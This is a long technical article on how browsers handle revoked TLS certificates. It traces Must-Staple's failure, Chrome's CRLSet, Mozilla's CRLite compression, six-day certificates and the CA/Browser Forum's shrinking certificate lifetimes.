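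If a site gets a million visits a month, a tenth of them from Firefox, and its server staples an OCSP response 99.9% of the time, Must-Staple would cause about 100 blocked visits a month. In return, it would protect only the site's Firefox users, and only if someone stole the key, the CA revoked the certificate and the thief kept attacking after the last "good" response had expired. The number of blocked visits could be far higher if the site used Apache or Nginx instead of Cloudflare's system. Few site owners would accept that trade-off. With so few Must-Staple certificates in use, other browser makers had little to gain from enforcing the requirement, and server developers had little reason to improve stapling quickly.

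Chung and colleagues were more hopeful, since only a handful of large CAs, browser makers and server projects had to act. But they doubted that browser makers would act first, because there was little incentive to make browsers hard-fail until the servers and responders worked.

Browser makers have led in other cases. Google set a deadline for CAs to enter their certificates in public logs, and the CAs complied because Chrome would otherwise have rejected the certificates. But that rule needed only the cooperation of the CAs, which are few and depend on browsers for their business. Must-Staple also depended on the people running millions of web servers, many of whom had never heard of stapling. Chrome could perhaps have pushed Apache and Nginx to fix their software sooner, but it would have had to block many working sites, and Firefox's experience suggests that Chrome's users would have blamed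 the browser.

### Withdrawal

Let's Encrypt, the CA that had issued nearly all Must-Staple certificates, announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) that it would drop Must-Staple as part of closing its OCSP service. Aas wrote that Must-Staple had failed to get wide browser support after many years, and that popular web servers still implemented stapling in ways that risked serious downtime.

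From 30 January 2025, Let's Encrypt refused requests for Must-Staple certificates from accounts that hadn't used the extension before. From 7 May it refused all such requests, including renewals. In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, one operator protested that people who had set up stapling badly had only themselves to blame. Few other operators still used Must-Staple. The hosting company WordPress VIP stopped stapling that spring, and its *Ending OCSP Stapling Support* (2025) reports that it checked its active customers and found none with a Must-Staple certificate.

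## How do revocation lists pushed to the browser change the failure?

Must-Staple depended on millions of server operators, but a browser maker can push revocation lists to its own users without waiting for anyone else. The browser downloads the list in the background and checks each certificate against its stored copy. It sends no query when the user loads a page, so an attacker on a café's network has no query to block.

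Langley announced such a list for Chrome in a February 2012 post on ImperialViolet. Two employees of the CA AffirmTrust had proposed the idea to CAs and browser makers the previous April. Until then, browser makers had responded to serious incidents by releasing a new browser version, which in Chrome took effect only after the user restarted the browser.

### What an attacker has to block

Mozilla's *Security/Features/Browser CRL*, an early plan for a revocation list in Firefox, called the method "not likely to be blocked by a network attacker". Langley wrote more precisely that an attacker can block the updates too, but has to "maintain the block constantly, from the time of revocation".

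Firefox now downloads updates every 12 hours, so suppose a customer's laptop downloads them at 6:00 and 18:00 every day. A CA revokes the bank's stolen certificate at 9:00 on Monday, and the thief attacks the customer in the café at 13:00 on Wednesday.

| Time | With a soft-fail online check, the thief must | With a pushed list, the thief must |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 (revocation) | do nothing | do nothing |
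| Monday 18:00 | do nothing | block the first update |
| Tuesday 6:00 and 18:00 | do nothing | block the second and third |
| Wednesday 6:00 | do nothing | block the fourth |
| Wednesday 13:00 (attack) | block one query | use the certificate |

The thief now has to block four updates in a row, on every network the laptop uses at home, at work and in between. If one gets through, the browser receives the revocation and the attack fails. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017), a research paper on sending every revocation to browsers, describes the same benefit.

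This rules out the attacker in the café, but not a government that controls all of the customer's connections. The timeline also has two gaps. Until 18:00 on Monday, the thief can use the certificate without blocking anything, and the real delay is longer because the browser maker first has to collect the CA's data. If the customer leaves the laptop closed from Sunday evening until Wednesday, it misses all four updates without the thief blocking them. When the customer opens it in the café, the thief only has to block the download that would bring it up to date.

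### Chrome's short list

Google's list is called the CRLSet. Langley intended it mainly for emergencies, but since Chrome would download a list anyway, he invited CAs to contribute their ordinary revocations too. Google had to be able to fetch a CA's CRL automatically, and it preferred CRLs that covered extended validation certificates or gave a reason for each revocation, because it could then leave out unimportant revocations.

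According to GRC, Google limited the CRLSet, the revocation list it pushed to Chrome, to 256 kB. Liu and colleagues reported that Google also dropped any CRL with too many entries, and accepted a revocation only if the CA gave no specific reason or reported a compromise. They found that the CRLSet contained 41,105 of the 11.46 million revocations in the CAs' own lists, or about 0.35%. For the thousand most popular sites, it contained 41 of 392 revocations.

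Coverage was much better for the few CRLs that Google used. For about three quarters of them, the CRLSet had every revocation with an accepted reason. Google added 60% of entries within a day of the revocation and over 90% within two days. But it added nothing for two weeks in late 2014, and it sometimes removed entries before the certificates expired, typically by about six months.

In 2025, Mozilla counted about 35,000 of 4 million revocations in Chrome's recent CRLSets, or roughly 1%. Schanck (2025), of Mozilla, cites a July 2024 email in *Clubcards for the WebPKI* in which the Chrome team said that Chrome had started to cover certificates revoked because of a compromised key and should block them within 24 to 48 hours. The CRLSet listed 28,669 certificates on 16 October 2024, and Schanck found 28,575 certificates on the web that CAs had revoked for key compromise. These totals don't prove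 that the certificates were the same, but they suggest that Chrome covers nearly every revocation labelled as key compromise and very few others.

Mozilla's own list, OneCRL, was shorter, with 8 entries when Liu and colleagues examined it and 357 in January 2017. It covered the intermediate certificates that CAs use to vouch for one another. One bad intermediate certificate can endanger any site, so a few hundred entries were useful, but OneCRL did not protect against a key stolen from a bank's server.

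### Should the browser maker choose?

Google justified a short list by saying that "the vast majority of revocations happen for purely administrative reasons". A browser that misses those puts almost nobody in danger. In April 2014 Langley added on ImperialViolet that phones have limited memory and bandwidth, and that Google might protect people better by using them for its list of dangerous websites. But the plan relied on CAs to separate important revocations from administrative ones, and he admitted that this "mostly hasn't happened".

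Mozilla argued that nobody can make this separation reliably. About half of all revocations have no reason code, and some of those probably involve security problems that the certificate's owner didn't want to advertise. When CAs do give reason codes, they use them inconsistently. Mozilla concluded that the only secure approach was to check every revocation.

Mozilla's *Introducing CRLite* (2020) had also argued on principle that a browser maker who honours only some revocations ignores the intentions of everyone else who asked for one. It considered the objection that honouring all revocations would let CAs censor websites by revoking their certificates, but replied that a censored site could go to another CA and that Mozilla could change its rules for CAs if this became a problem.

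Google and Mozilla can both be right about the facts, because most revocations may be harmless even though the labels don't show which ones are not. Whether a browser should enforce every revocation then depends on the drawbacks of including the harmless ones. One drawback is that visitors are blocked from genuine sites whose owners forgot to install a new certificate. The larger problem in 2014 was the size of the list. Langley estimated that the 4.2 million revocations he had found in a quick search would take up 39 MB in Chrome's format.

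### Knowing every certificate

Serial numbers are hard to compress because most of them are long and random. Larisch and colleagues avoided this problem by using the fact that a browser only needs to look up certificates that exist. If the browser maker knows all of them, it can send just enough data to tell the revoked ones from the valid ones.

Certificate transparency logs, the public logs in which CAs enter new certificates, made this possible. In *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, Ristić (2025) dates the change to April 2018, when use of the logs became widespread. The researchers had started earlier, so they combined the logs with scans of the internet and found 30 million valid certificates.

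The researchers also needed the revocation status of each certificate. Let's Encrypt didn't publish CRLs at the time, so the researchers got permission to send its responders about 12 million OCSP queries, which took around 11 hours. Mozilla later required CAs to disclose their CRLs in a shared database, and its servers now download the CRLs instead.

### A cascade of filters

The original CRLite uses Bloom filters, which are rows of bits that all start at 0. To store a certificate, a program runs it through hash functions that each pick a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a certificate, the program checks the bits at that certificate's positions. If any is 0, the certificate is definitely not in the filter. If all are 1, it may have been stored, or other certificates may have set the same bits.

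In a small example, CAs have issued eight certificates, A to H, and revoked A and B. The first filter has eight bits and two hash functions. Adding A sets bits 2 and 5 to 1, and adding B sets bits 5 and 7. Certificate E maps to bits 1 and 5, and bit 1 is still 0, so E is not revoked. Certificate C maps to bits 2 and 7. A set the first and B set the second, so C looks revoked although it isn't, which makes it a false positive. In this example, D is also a false positive.

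Because Mozilla knows all eight certificates, it can look up each one and find these mistakes before sending anything. It stores C and D in a second filter, as exceptions to the first, and then looks up A and B in that second filter. If A turns up there by accident, Mozilla stores A in a third filter and looks up C and D in that one. If neither turns up, the cascade is finished.

| Certificate | In filter 1 (A, B)? | In filter 2 (C, D)? | In filter 3 (A)? | Result |
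|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Revoked |
| B | Yes | No | | Revoked |
| C and D | Yes | Yes | No | Not revoked |
| E, F, G and H | No | | | Not revoked |

The browser works through the filters in order and stops at the first "no". The result is correct for all eight of these certificates, even though each filter alone can be wrong. For a ninth certificate that Mozilla didn't know about, the result would be meaningless, so the browser also has to check whether the cascade covers a certificate. It can do this using the signed log timestamps that come with the certificate.

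### How small can the list be?

Suppose CAs have revoked R of N certificates. The data has to single out one set of R certificates from all the sets of that size, and there are N! / (R!(N − R)!) of those. Telling them apart takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. When R is much smaller than N, this comes to about

R × log₂(eN/R) bits,

where e is about 2.718. No method can use fewer bits on average if every set of R certificates is equally likely.

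On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's servers had records of 903 million certificates (N), of which CAs had revoked 8.7 million (R). The bound, log₂(eN/R), is therefore about 8.1 bits for each revoked certificate, or about 8.9 MB in total. The filter cascade for that day took 15.1 MB. A formula from Larisch and colleagues for the size of a cascade, 1.44 × R × log₂(N/R) + 4.2 × R bits, also gives 15.1 MB.

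Mozilla had tried cascades in test versions of Firefox and with 1% of ordinary users. By mid-2024 the average cascade was 18 MB, and a user would have had to download about 26 MB every ten days, including updates. Mozilla considered that too much data to turn cascades on for everyone.

Schanck replaced the cascade with a design called a Clubcard, which took 7.0 MB for the same certificates.

The first is the use of a ribbon filter, an idea that the cryptographer Mike Hamburg presented in 2022. A ribbon filter is also a string of bits, and a hash function again picks positions in it for each certificate. The browser adds up the bits at those positions, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Mozilla chooses the bits by solving a system of equations so that the sum is 0 for every revoked certificate. For a valid certificate the sum is 0 or 1 by chance, so with one string it is 0 for about half of the valid certificates.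 With six strings, all six sums are 0 for only about 1 in 64.

With a million certificates and 10,000 revocations, a Clubcard works like this:

1. Six strings of about 10,000 bits each give 0 for all the revoked certificates, and by chance for about 15,500 of the valid ones.
2. One more string, of about 25,500 bits, separates these two groups exactly. Its sums are 0 for the revoked certificates and 1 for the valid ones that got through.

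This takes about 10.9 kB, including a 2% margin that makes the equations solvable. The bound is 10.1 kB, and the formula for a cascade gives 17.2 kB. In Schanck's simulation with sets of this size, Clubcards averaged 11.1 kB.

Mozilla also builds a separate test for each issuer, which is how the real list got below the bound. The bound assumes that every set of revoked certificates is equally likely, but some CAs revoke far more of their certificates than others. Suppose two CAs have issued 1,000 certificates each. Telling browsers which 100 of the 2,000 are revoked takes about 570 bits. If all 100 belong to the first CA, identifying them among its 1,000 certificates takes about 465 bits, plus a note that the second CA has revoked nothing.

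With the numbers from October 2024, this lowers the bound from 8.9 to 6.3 MB. Also separating certificates by hour of expiry would lower it to 5.2 MB, though the extra labels would offset some of the reduction.

By August 2025 the full list took 4 MB for about 4 million revocations, or one byte each. If there were still around 900 million certificates, the simple bound would be 4.6 MB.

### Langley's forecast

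In his 2014 post, Langley also estimated how large a list of all revocations would be if it were sent to every browser. He expected the number of revocations to double a couple of times in five years as more sites adopted HTTPS. He added another doubling because people would use revocation more if it worked. For example, a CA could issue a five-year certificate, charge for it yearly, and revoke it if the customer stopped paying. With these assumptions, he estimated about 35 million revocations and 300 MB of data.

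Mozilla advertises a 2025 figure of 300 kB a day, a thousand times less, but the two aren't directly comparable because Langley was describing the full list and said he had no figures for daily updates. The full list in 2025 was 4 MB, 75 times smaller than he forecast. Two changes contributed about equally to that gap. The encoding cut the space for each revocation by a factor of nearly nine, and there were 4 million revocations instead of 35 million. CAs can remove a revoked certificate from their lists when it expires, and certificates no longer last five years.

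Langley had mentioned that a similar compact data structure might help, but he worried about false positives and slow storage on phones. He was right about the size of a plain list, since the CAs' own CRLs came to 300 MB in 2025.

The list would grow if a large CA had to revoke many certificates at once. Schanck considered a CA with 180 million certificates that normally accounts for about 0.3 MB of the list. Its share would grow to 10.6 MB if it revoked 14 million certificates because of a week-long mistake, and to 25.4 MB if it revoked a random half of all its certificates. Users would therefore have to download the most data during a crisis like Heartbleed, when they need it soonest. Separating certificates by expiry date would help with a week-long mistake, because the affected certificates would mostly expire around the same time. The CA's share would then be at most 2.2 MB, which it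 would reach if it revoked half of the affected certificates.

### Deployment in Firefox

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released on 1 April 2025. In August it announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP checks for domain-validated certificates, the ordinary kind, for which a CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain.

The median TLS handshake time in Firefox fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as the share of revocation checks that used CRLite rose from 0 to 80%. In an earlier experiment with Firefox 130, the average fell from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds. The average is much higher than the median because a minority of handshakes are very slow. Both fell mainly because Firefox no longer had to wait for responders.

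Mozilla also had to decide how often to send updates. Schanck estimated the cost of several schedules, in which longer gaps between updates also go with less frequent downloads of the full list:

| Time between updates | Full list every | Download per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

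Firefox now receives revocation updates every 12 hours. Compared with a 6-hour schedule, this saves each user about 200 kB a day but gives a thief up to six more hours to use a newly revoked certificate.

### When the list is old or missing

Larisch and colleagues argued that browsers with CRLite could fail closed, because each certificate's revocation status would always be available on the user's machine. This holds only while the filter containing that information is up to date. They acknowledged that filters would slowly go out of date if an attacker kept the download servers offline for a long time.

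A stale list still fails open. If a CA revoked a certificate after the browser's last successful update, the list may cover that certificate without marking it as revoked, and the browser then accepts it. Under soft-fail, the browser could detect that a query had gone unanswered, but a stale list returns "not revoked", which looks the same as a correct result.

An out-of-date list does less damage than a blocked OCSP query, because the browser still rejects every certificate revoked before the last update. On 17 October 2024, Schanck found 28,637 certificates revoked for key compromise, of which 400 were new since the day before. A list one day old would have missed about 1.4% of them. But someone who has just stolen a key is more likely to have the key to one of those 400 than this percentage suggests.

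Mozilla's *Design of the CRLite Infrastructure* (2020) explained that Firefox would fall back to OCSP, another soft-fail check, if its stored filters were too old. An attacker who had blocked the filter updates could block the OCSP query as well. Since Firefox 142, the browser no longer makes this second check for most websites, and many certificates no longer contain an OCSP responder address anyway. *Enforce CRLite revoked status when OCSP confirmation fails*, a change to Firefox's code, includes the comment "just assume it is good" for OCSP checks where there is no such address.

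Chrome's CRLSet can have an expiry date, according to Chromium's source code. The copy that GRC downloaded on 23 April 2014 was due to expire four days later. According to an older Chromium page, Chrome made an online check if a fresh CRLSet didn't cover an extended validation certificate, but generally made none for ordinary certificates. Chrome now doesn't normally make online checks at all, so when the list expires, it presumably accepts any certificate that isn't on it.

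A browser could instead refuse every certificate once its list was, say, a week old. But someone in a hotel opening a laptop that had been off for two weeks would then face the captive portal problem, because the browser would need a fresh list before it could show the login page.

Schanck found that CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks in test versions of Firefox. For 5%, the list didn't cover the certificate, probably because it was too new or came from a company's private CA. For the other 2%, the browser hadn't downloaded a list, since a new installation of Firefox doesn't include one.

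These cases became more important in May 2025, when Let's Encrypt stopped putting a responder address in its certificates. In the bug report Mozilla's *[meta] Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism*, a user said that Firefox 138 on Windows and Android accepted a test certificate that Let's Encrypt had revoked nine days earlier. Firefox still accepted it after the user waited five minutes for any downloads and restarted the browser.

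The user suspected a setting that made Firefox confirm each "revoked" result from CRLite with an OCSP query. Mozilla had added this step because logs sometimes publish certificates late, which could make CRLite mistake a valid certificate for a revoked one. Firefox might have ignored the "revoked" result if there was no OCSP responder to confirm it.

But a developer explained that Firefox enforced CRLite's result if a certificate had no responder address or the responder didn't reply. Firefox had accepted the certificate because the list hadn't arrived yet. It downloads the list when the computer is idle, and five minutes with a new profile hadn't been enough. The user confirmed that Firefox rejected the certificate with its default settings once the files had arrived.

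The claim that Firefox 138 accepted revoked Let's Encrypt certificates was true of new profiles but not in general. A new profile had neither a revocation list nor a responder to query, and Firefox opened the page without any sign that it hadn't checked the certificate. The user also found no working protection in Firefox for Android, the email program Thunderbird, or version 128 of Firefox's extended support release, which many organisations use. For users of those programs, Let's Encrypt had removed the old safeguard before Mozilla delivered the new one.

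This may also bear on Huston's test of April 2026, in which Firefox 148 accepted a certificate 48 hours after he had obtained and revoked it. A log can take up to 24 hours to publish a certificate, and CRLite doesn't treat a certificate as covered until that period has passed. The next update can be up to 12 hours later, so a revocation should normally reach Firefox within about a day and a half. Two days should therefore have been enough, but left little margin for a late download.

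### Merkle Tree Certificates

Google may soon change the certificates themselves. Future quantum computers could forge today's signatures, and the replacements are much larger. One standard quantum-resistant signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current one (Chopra and Rathi, 2026, *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core*). With Merkle Tree Certificates, a CA combines many certificates in a tree of hashes and signs only the top. Each website sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the tree.

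Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes an experiment with Cloudflare that was already running in February. Google plans to invite operators of certificate logs to help launch the new certificates in early 2027, and to settle the requirements for other CAs soon after that phase begins. Those CAs could join from the third quarter.

A CA can't issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree, so the system would come with a complete list of certificates, which Mozilla has to compile for CRLite. Each certificate's serial number is also its position in the CA's log. Chopra and Rathi, who adapted the design for private networks such as phone companies' networks, use these numbers to revoke certificates in ranges. Larisch and colleagues had pointed out that a revocation list can be as small as information theory allows if sender and receiver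 share an ordered list of all certificates. A numbered log could provide that order.

Google's plans for revocation are still vague. It writes that the new system might replace CRLs and "focus only on key compromise events". This would formalize what Chrome's list already seems to do. It would also save data, since Schanck estimated that CRLite could deliver key-compromise revocations alone using 4.8 kB per user per day.

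Mozilla's objection would still apply, because a browser would depend on site owners to admit that someone had stolen their keys. Browsers would also need another way to block fraudulent certificates like those from DigiNotar, unless Google defines key compromise broadly, because the intruder there used new keys rather than stolen ones.

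## Can certificates that expire in days replace revocation checks?

A pushed revocation list still has to reach the browser, and a thief who blocks it can keep using a revoked certificate. Langley had proposed a way around this in March 2011, at the end of the ImperialViolet post about his broken proxy. CAs could issue certificates that last a few days and "forget about revocation altogether". The website could keep the same private key, and its server would regularly download a new certificate, much as servers that use stapling download OCSP responses. To cancel a certificate, the CA would stop renewing it.

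### What the attacker now has to do

If a browser never receives notice that the CA has revoked a certificate, it keeps accepting that certificate until it expires. That can take up to a year for a one-year certificate but at most six days for a six-day one, after which the website has to present a new certificate.

The attacker in the café with the bank's stolen key can keep using a revoked one-year certificate by blocking the customer's OCSP query or list updates. But a six-day certificate soon expires even if the attacker blocks the customer's traffic, and only the CA can sign a new one.

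The browser needs only the date in the certificate and its own clock to enforce this. (A laptop whose clock is two days slow would accept the certificate for two extra days.)

Expiry is a form of hard-fail, since the browser rejects a site that can't show a current certificate. It is more practical than hard-fail OCSP because the server has days to get a new certificate, while a browser waits only a second or two for an OCSP response. Langley wrote that if certificates lasted days, nobody would care if a CA went down for six hours, and only an outage lasting days would be a problem.

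If a certificate lasts L hours and the server renews it after r hours, the site can survive a CA outage of up to L − r hours. Let's Encrypt's six-day certificates last 160 hours, and *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* (Aas, 2025) recommends renewing them every two to three days. A server that renews after 72 hours has a buffer of 88 hours, or more than three and a half days.

### Six-day certificates at Let's Encrypt

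Let's Encrypt issued its first six-day certificate to itself on 19 February 2025 and revoked it immediately, so that its staff could watch the whole life cycle. It opened the option to everyone on 15 January 2026, as McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. In APNIC's April 2026 article, Huston nevertheless quoted Langley's proposal and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had done this in the 15 years since.

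Huston was more accurate in a comment under his article, where he complained that website owners now have to request a new certificate each time, whereas in Langley's version the server would only have downloaded a fresh copy. Another commenter recalled that Verisign issued 48-hour certificates for mobile phones in the late 1990s and renewed them daily, because those phones couldn't handle CRLs. If the commenter remembered correctly, the idea is older than Langley's post.

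A site owner gets a six-day certificate by selecting the "shortlived" profile in the software that requests certificates. Let's Encrypt planned to leave OCSP and CRL addresses out of these certificates, although the first one still had an OCSP address. Let's Encrypt also issues certificates for IP addresses, which must be short-lived because IP addresses change hands more often than domain names.

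Few sites have switched to six-day certificates. McPherrin wrote that Let's Encrypt had no plan to make them the default, since many site owners haven't fully automated renewal. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that 0.3% of 658,294 certificates from popular sites had lifetimes of 47 days or less, so at most 0.3% were six-day certificates. About 77% lasted between 48 and 90 days, and nearly all of those lasted 90.

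### The rule that made OCSP optional

Let's Encrypt could leave out the addresses because the industry had changed its rules. The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers set common requirements for certificates, adopted the change in July 2023. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), 28 of the 29 CAs that voted were in favour, along with Google, Mozilla and Apple. From March 2024:

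- CAs could stop offering OCSP.
- They had to publish CRLs, and to issue a new one within 24 hours of recording a revocation.
- A certificate valid for ten days or less counted as short-lived. It needed no CRL or OCSP address, and the CA didn't have to revoke it.

The ten-day limit matched the longest time the rules let a CRL or an OCSP answer stay valid. The information in a ten-day-old "good" answer is no more recent than that in a ten-day-old certificate, so exempting short-lived certificates weakened security very little.

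The Chrome Root Program, the Google team that decides which CAs Chrome trusts, had proposed the ballot. It argued in *SC-63* that the major browsers reliably enforce expiry but not revocation. It had also considered Must-Staple, but in February 2023 only about 0.06% of valid certificates had the mark, and servers stapled an answer on about 8% of connections in a test version of Firefox. Must-Staple would also have left the web dependent on OCSP responders, which had a long record of incidents.

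One participant worried that CRLs could bring back the privacy problem. A CA may split its CRL into parts, and if a part covered only one site, anyone who saw a browser download it would know which site the user was visiting. Pushed lists avoid this because the browser maker downloads the CRLs.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version that took effect in June 2026, keeps the exemption but limits it to certificates valid for seven days or less. The CA must still revoke any other certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that someone has stolen its key.

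### Let's Encrypt turns off OCSP

Let's Encrypt also used its new freedom to close its OCSP service. It stopped putting responder addresses in certificates on 7 May 2025 and turned the responders off on 6 August. By then every certificate with a responder address had expired, because none lasted longer than 90 days. CAs must run a responder for as long as any valid certificate points to it, so if Let's Encrypt had issued five-year certificates, as CAs could in 2014, it would have had to keep its responders running until 2030.

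Aas writes in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt ended the service mainly to protect privacy. Let's Encrypt didn't deliberately keep records of who had asked about which site, but it could have kept them by accident, or a court could have forced it to collect them. It also wanted a simpler system, which is easier to run reliably and within the rules. At its peak in early 2025, the service received about 340 billion requests a month. The CDN Akamai, which had donated its services for ten years, handled more than 140,000 requests a second, and Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000.

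Aas didn't mention Langley's main complaint, that attackers can block the query. OCSP's risk to users' privacy and its burden on the CA were apparently reason enough to shut the service down, even without considering how little protection soft-fail gave.

Browsers had other sources of revocation data, in principle, but Aas warned in December 2024 that some other software might have trouble. He told people who used Let's Encrypt certificates for VPNs to check that their programs worked without a responder address.

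### The 47-day schedule

Certificates that don't qualify as short-lived are getting shorter lifetimes too. In April 2025 the Forum adopted a schedule that reduces both the maximum lifetime of a certificate and how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain.

| Starting date | Longest certificate | Longest reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
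| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

Clint Wilson of Apple proposed the schedule. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 CAs voted for it, none voted against and five abstained, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. The earlier limit of 398 days was more contentious. In *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, Ristić (2025) recalls that Apple imposed that limit in 2020 after the CAs refused to accept shorter lifetimes.

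The ballot gives several reasons for shorter lifetimes besides stolen keys. A CA checks the facts in a certificate when issuing it, but they become less likely to be true over time, for example because the domain has a new owner. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when a CA issues a certificate improperly. Revocation is supposed to deal with such cases, but it requires several parties to act, and CAs don't always revoke on time even when everyone knows which certificates are affected. The ballot calls the enforcement of expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison.

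Helme's data already showed the new limits three months after the first cut, when the most common lifetime for certificates from DigiCert, a large commercial CA, was 199 days. Let's Encrypt has offered 45-day certificates as an option since May 2026 and will cut its default from 90 to 64 days in February 2027. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

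A 47-day certificate lasts far longer than the seven-day limit for short-lived certificates, so CAs must still revoke these certificates and publish CRLs. But the lists should get smaller, because fewer certificates will need revoking before they expire and CAs can remove each entry sooner.

### How long can a thief use a stolen key?

The different methods are easiest to compare in a single case. Suppose a thief copies the bank's private key just after the CA has issued the certificate, which gives the thief as much time as possible. The comparison also assumes the following:

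- The thief can't get a new certificate, and all clocks are right.
- The bank makes a new key each time it renews its certificate.
- Where the bank discovers the theft, it does so after two days. The CA revokes the certificate one day later and publishes the new CRL one day after that, which are the longest delays the rules allow.
- OCSP answers last ten days, also the maximum, and browsers enforce Must-Staple.
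- The browser gets a pushed list within 12 hours of the new CRL, unless the thief blocks it.

The figures are days from the theft until the victim's browser rejects the certificate.

| Protection | Bank discovers the theft, thief controls only the café's network | Bank discovers the theft, thief controls every network the victim uses | Nobody discovers the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-fail OCSP, 398-day certificate | 398 | 398 | 398 |
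| Must-Staple, 398-day certificate | 13 | 13 | 398 |
| Pushed list, 398-day certificate | 4.5 | 398 | 398 |
| 6-day certificate, no check | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 47-day certificate, no check | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| 398-day certificate, no check | 398 | 398 | 398 |

When an attacker blocks OCSP requests, soft-fail checking gives the same result as no check at all. Must-Staple takes 13 days to stop the attacker, who can keep presenting a "good" response issued just before the certificate was revoked on day three. That response stays valid for ten more days.

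The pushed list is the fastest method in the first column. With these delays, it takes effect two and a half days after the bank discovers the theft, so it is faster than the six-day certificate if the bank notices within about four days. But it fails completely if the thief can block every update or if nobody reports the theft. The six-day certificate performs equally well in all three columns because it doesn't depend on updates arriving or on anyone noticing the theft.

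The pushed list is still clearly useful for a 47-day certificate. A browser that checks both the list and the expiry date would reject the certificate after 4.5 days in the first column and after 47 days in the other two.

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that the bank changes its key. Langley pointed out that a site could keep the same key and replace only the certificate. This makes renewal simpler, but certificates are public, so a thief with the key could copy the new certificate from the bank's site and continue impersonating the bank. If nobody discovered the theft, the thief could do this for as long as the bank kept the key. Changing the key doesn't help much if the thief can still get into the server and copy the new one.

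### Attacks that take minutes

Huston doubts that the planned reductions in certificate lifetimes will make much difference. He argues that attackers now carry out a compromise in minutes, so a 45-day certificate is "pretty much the equivalent" of a 90-day one, and a seven-day certificate is probably no better than a 45-day one.

Huston is right about a thief who wants to attack one particular person and already controls that person's connection, because such a thief may need the key for only ten minutes. A pushed revocation list that takes days to arrive wouldn't stop this attack either, and he makes the same complaint about every form of revocation.

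Other attacks do more damage the longer they last. The DigiNotar attacker used a fraudulent certificate for weeks. A thief in a café has to wait for the bank's customers to come in, so 90 days would bring roughly twice as many victims as 45. Huston's argument also leaves out the ballot's other reasons, such as domains that change owners, where the problem can last for months even if nobody attacks quickly. Shortening certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 is therefore probably a modest improvement, and shortening them to seven a larger one, though neither helps the first victim.

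Huston prefers to publish websites' public keys in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address-lookup system, with signatures to prevent tampering. Copies of DNS records expire after hours or days, and computers must then fetch them again. This approach also relies on expiry, but with shorter periods.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also leave less time to repair a CA outage. A thief who steals a site's private key can use it until the certificate expires, but the site can survive an outage only for the time left on its certificate when renewal is due, which is always less than the full lifetime. To limit thieves to ten minutes, a site would need a new certificate at least every ten minutes, and it would go offline if its CA failed for longer than that. The CA would again need to be almost perfectly reliable, the requirement that made hard-fail OCSP impractical, although only servers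 would have to reach it, not every visitor.

### When renewal fails

Let's Encrypt's list of incidents includes a complete outage of its certificate issuance service in July 2025 and another outage in December. On 8 May 2026 it deliberately stopped issuing certificates after discovering that two of its intermediate certificates lacked a required marking, as Let's Encrypt explained in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Issuance stopped at 18:37 UTC and restarted at 21:03, according to the status updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026).

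SSL Dragon's *Let’s Encrypt Pauses Certificate Issuance After Internal Error* (2026) reports that existing certificates stayed valid during those two and a half hours, but automatic renewals failed. A server that renewed its six-day certificates on schedule had at least 88 hours to try again. The failure affected only people who needed a certificate for a new site that evening or had put off renewing one that was about to expire.

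To take these sites offline by flooding the CA, an attacker would have to keep it down for more than three days. That is much harder than the brief attack that would have been enough under hard-fail OCSP, but a successful attack would affect every customer with six-day certificates who hadn't arranged a second CA.

The site's own renewal software is more likely to cause trouble than a long CA outage. If a server normally renews a 90-day certificate after 60 days and the software breaks, the owner has a month to notice. With a six-day certificate due for renewal on Thursday at 18:00, the site goes down on Monday at 10:00, and the owner may have been away from work all weekend. For this reason, Let's Encrypt's decision to let site owners choose looks sensible. Aas advised them to run the software at least once a day, partly so that Let's Encrypt can signal when a certificate needs early renewal.

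Huston also doubted that CAs built for long-lived certificates could issue so many short-lived ones. According to a comment under his article, Let's Encrypt has 612 million active certificates. If they were all six-day certificates and servers renewed them every three days, Let's Encrypt would have to issue about 204 million a day, or 2,400 a second. That is 20 times what it would issue if servers renewed 90-day certificates every 60 days. Its own servers used to handle far more OCSP requests, 15,000 a second, but issuing a certificate takes more work than answering a query, since the CA may have to check the domain again and must enter the certificate in public logs. The Chrome Root Program expected that log operators might have to divide those logs into shorter periods, though none had raised concerns by the time of the ballot.

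### Attackers who can get new certificates

Short-lived certificates limit the use of a stolen key only if the attacker can't renew them. Huston warned that an attacker could use a stolen key to get a certificate for a different key. The attacker would also have to pass the CA's test of domain control, but one who can do that can renew every few days, as the real owner would.

Since March 2025, the rules have required certificate authorities to repeat many domain checks from several places on the internet, which should catch an attacker who has redirected traffic in only one region. The repeated checks don't catch an attacker who intercepts traffic close to the server or controls the domain name itself.

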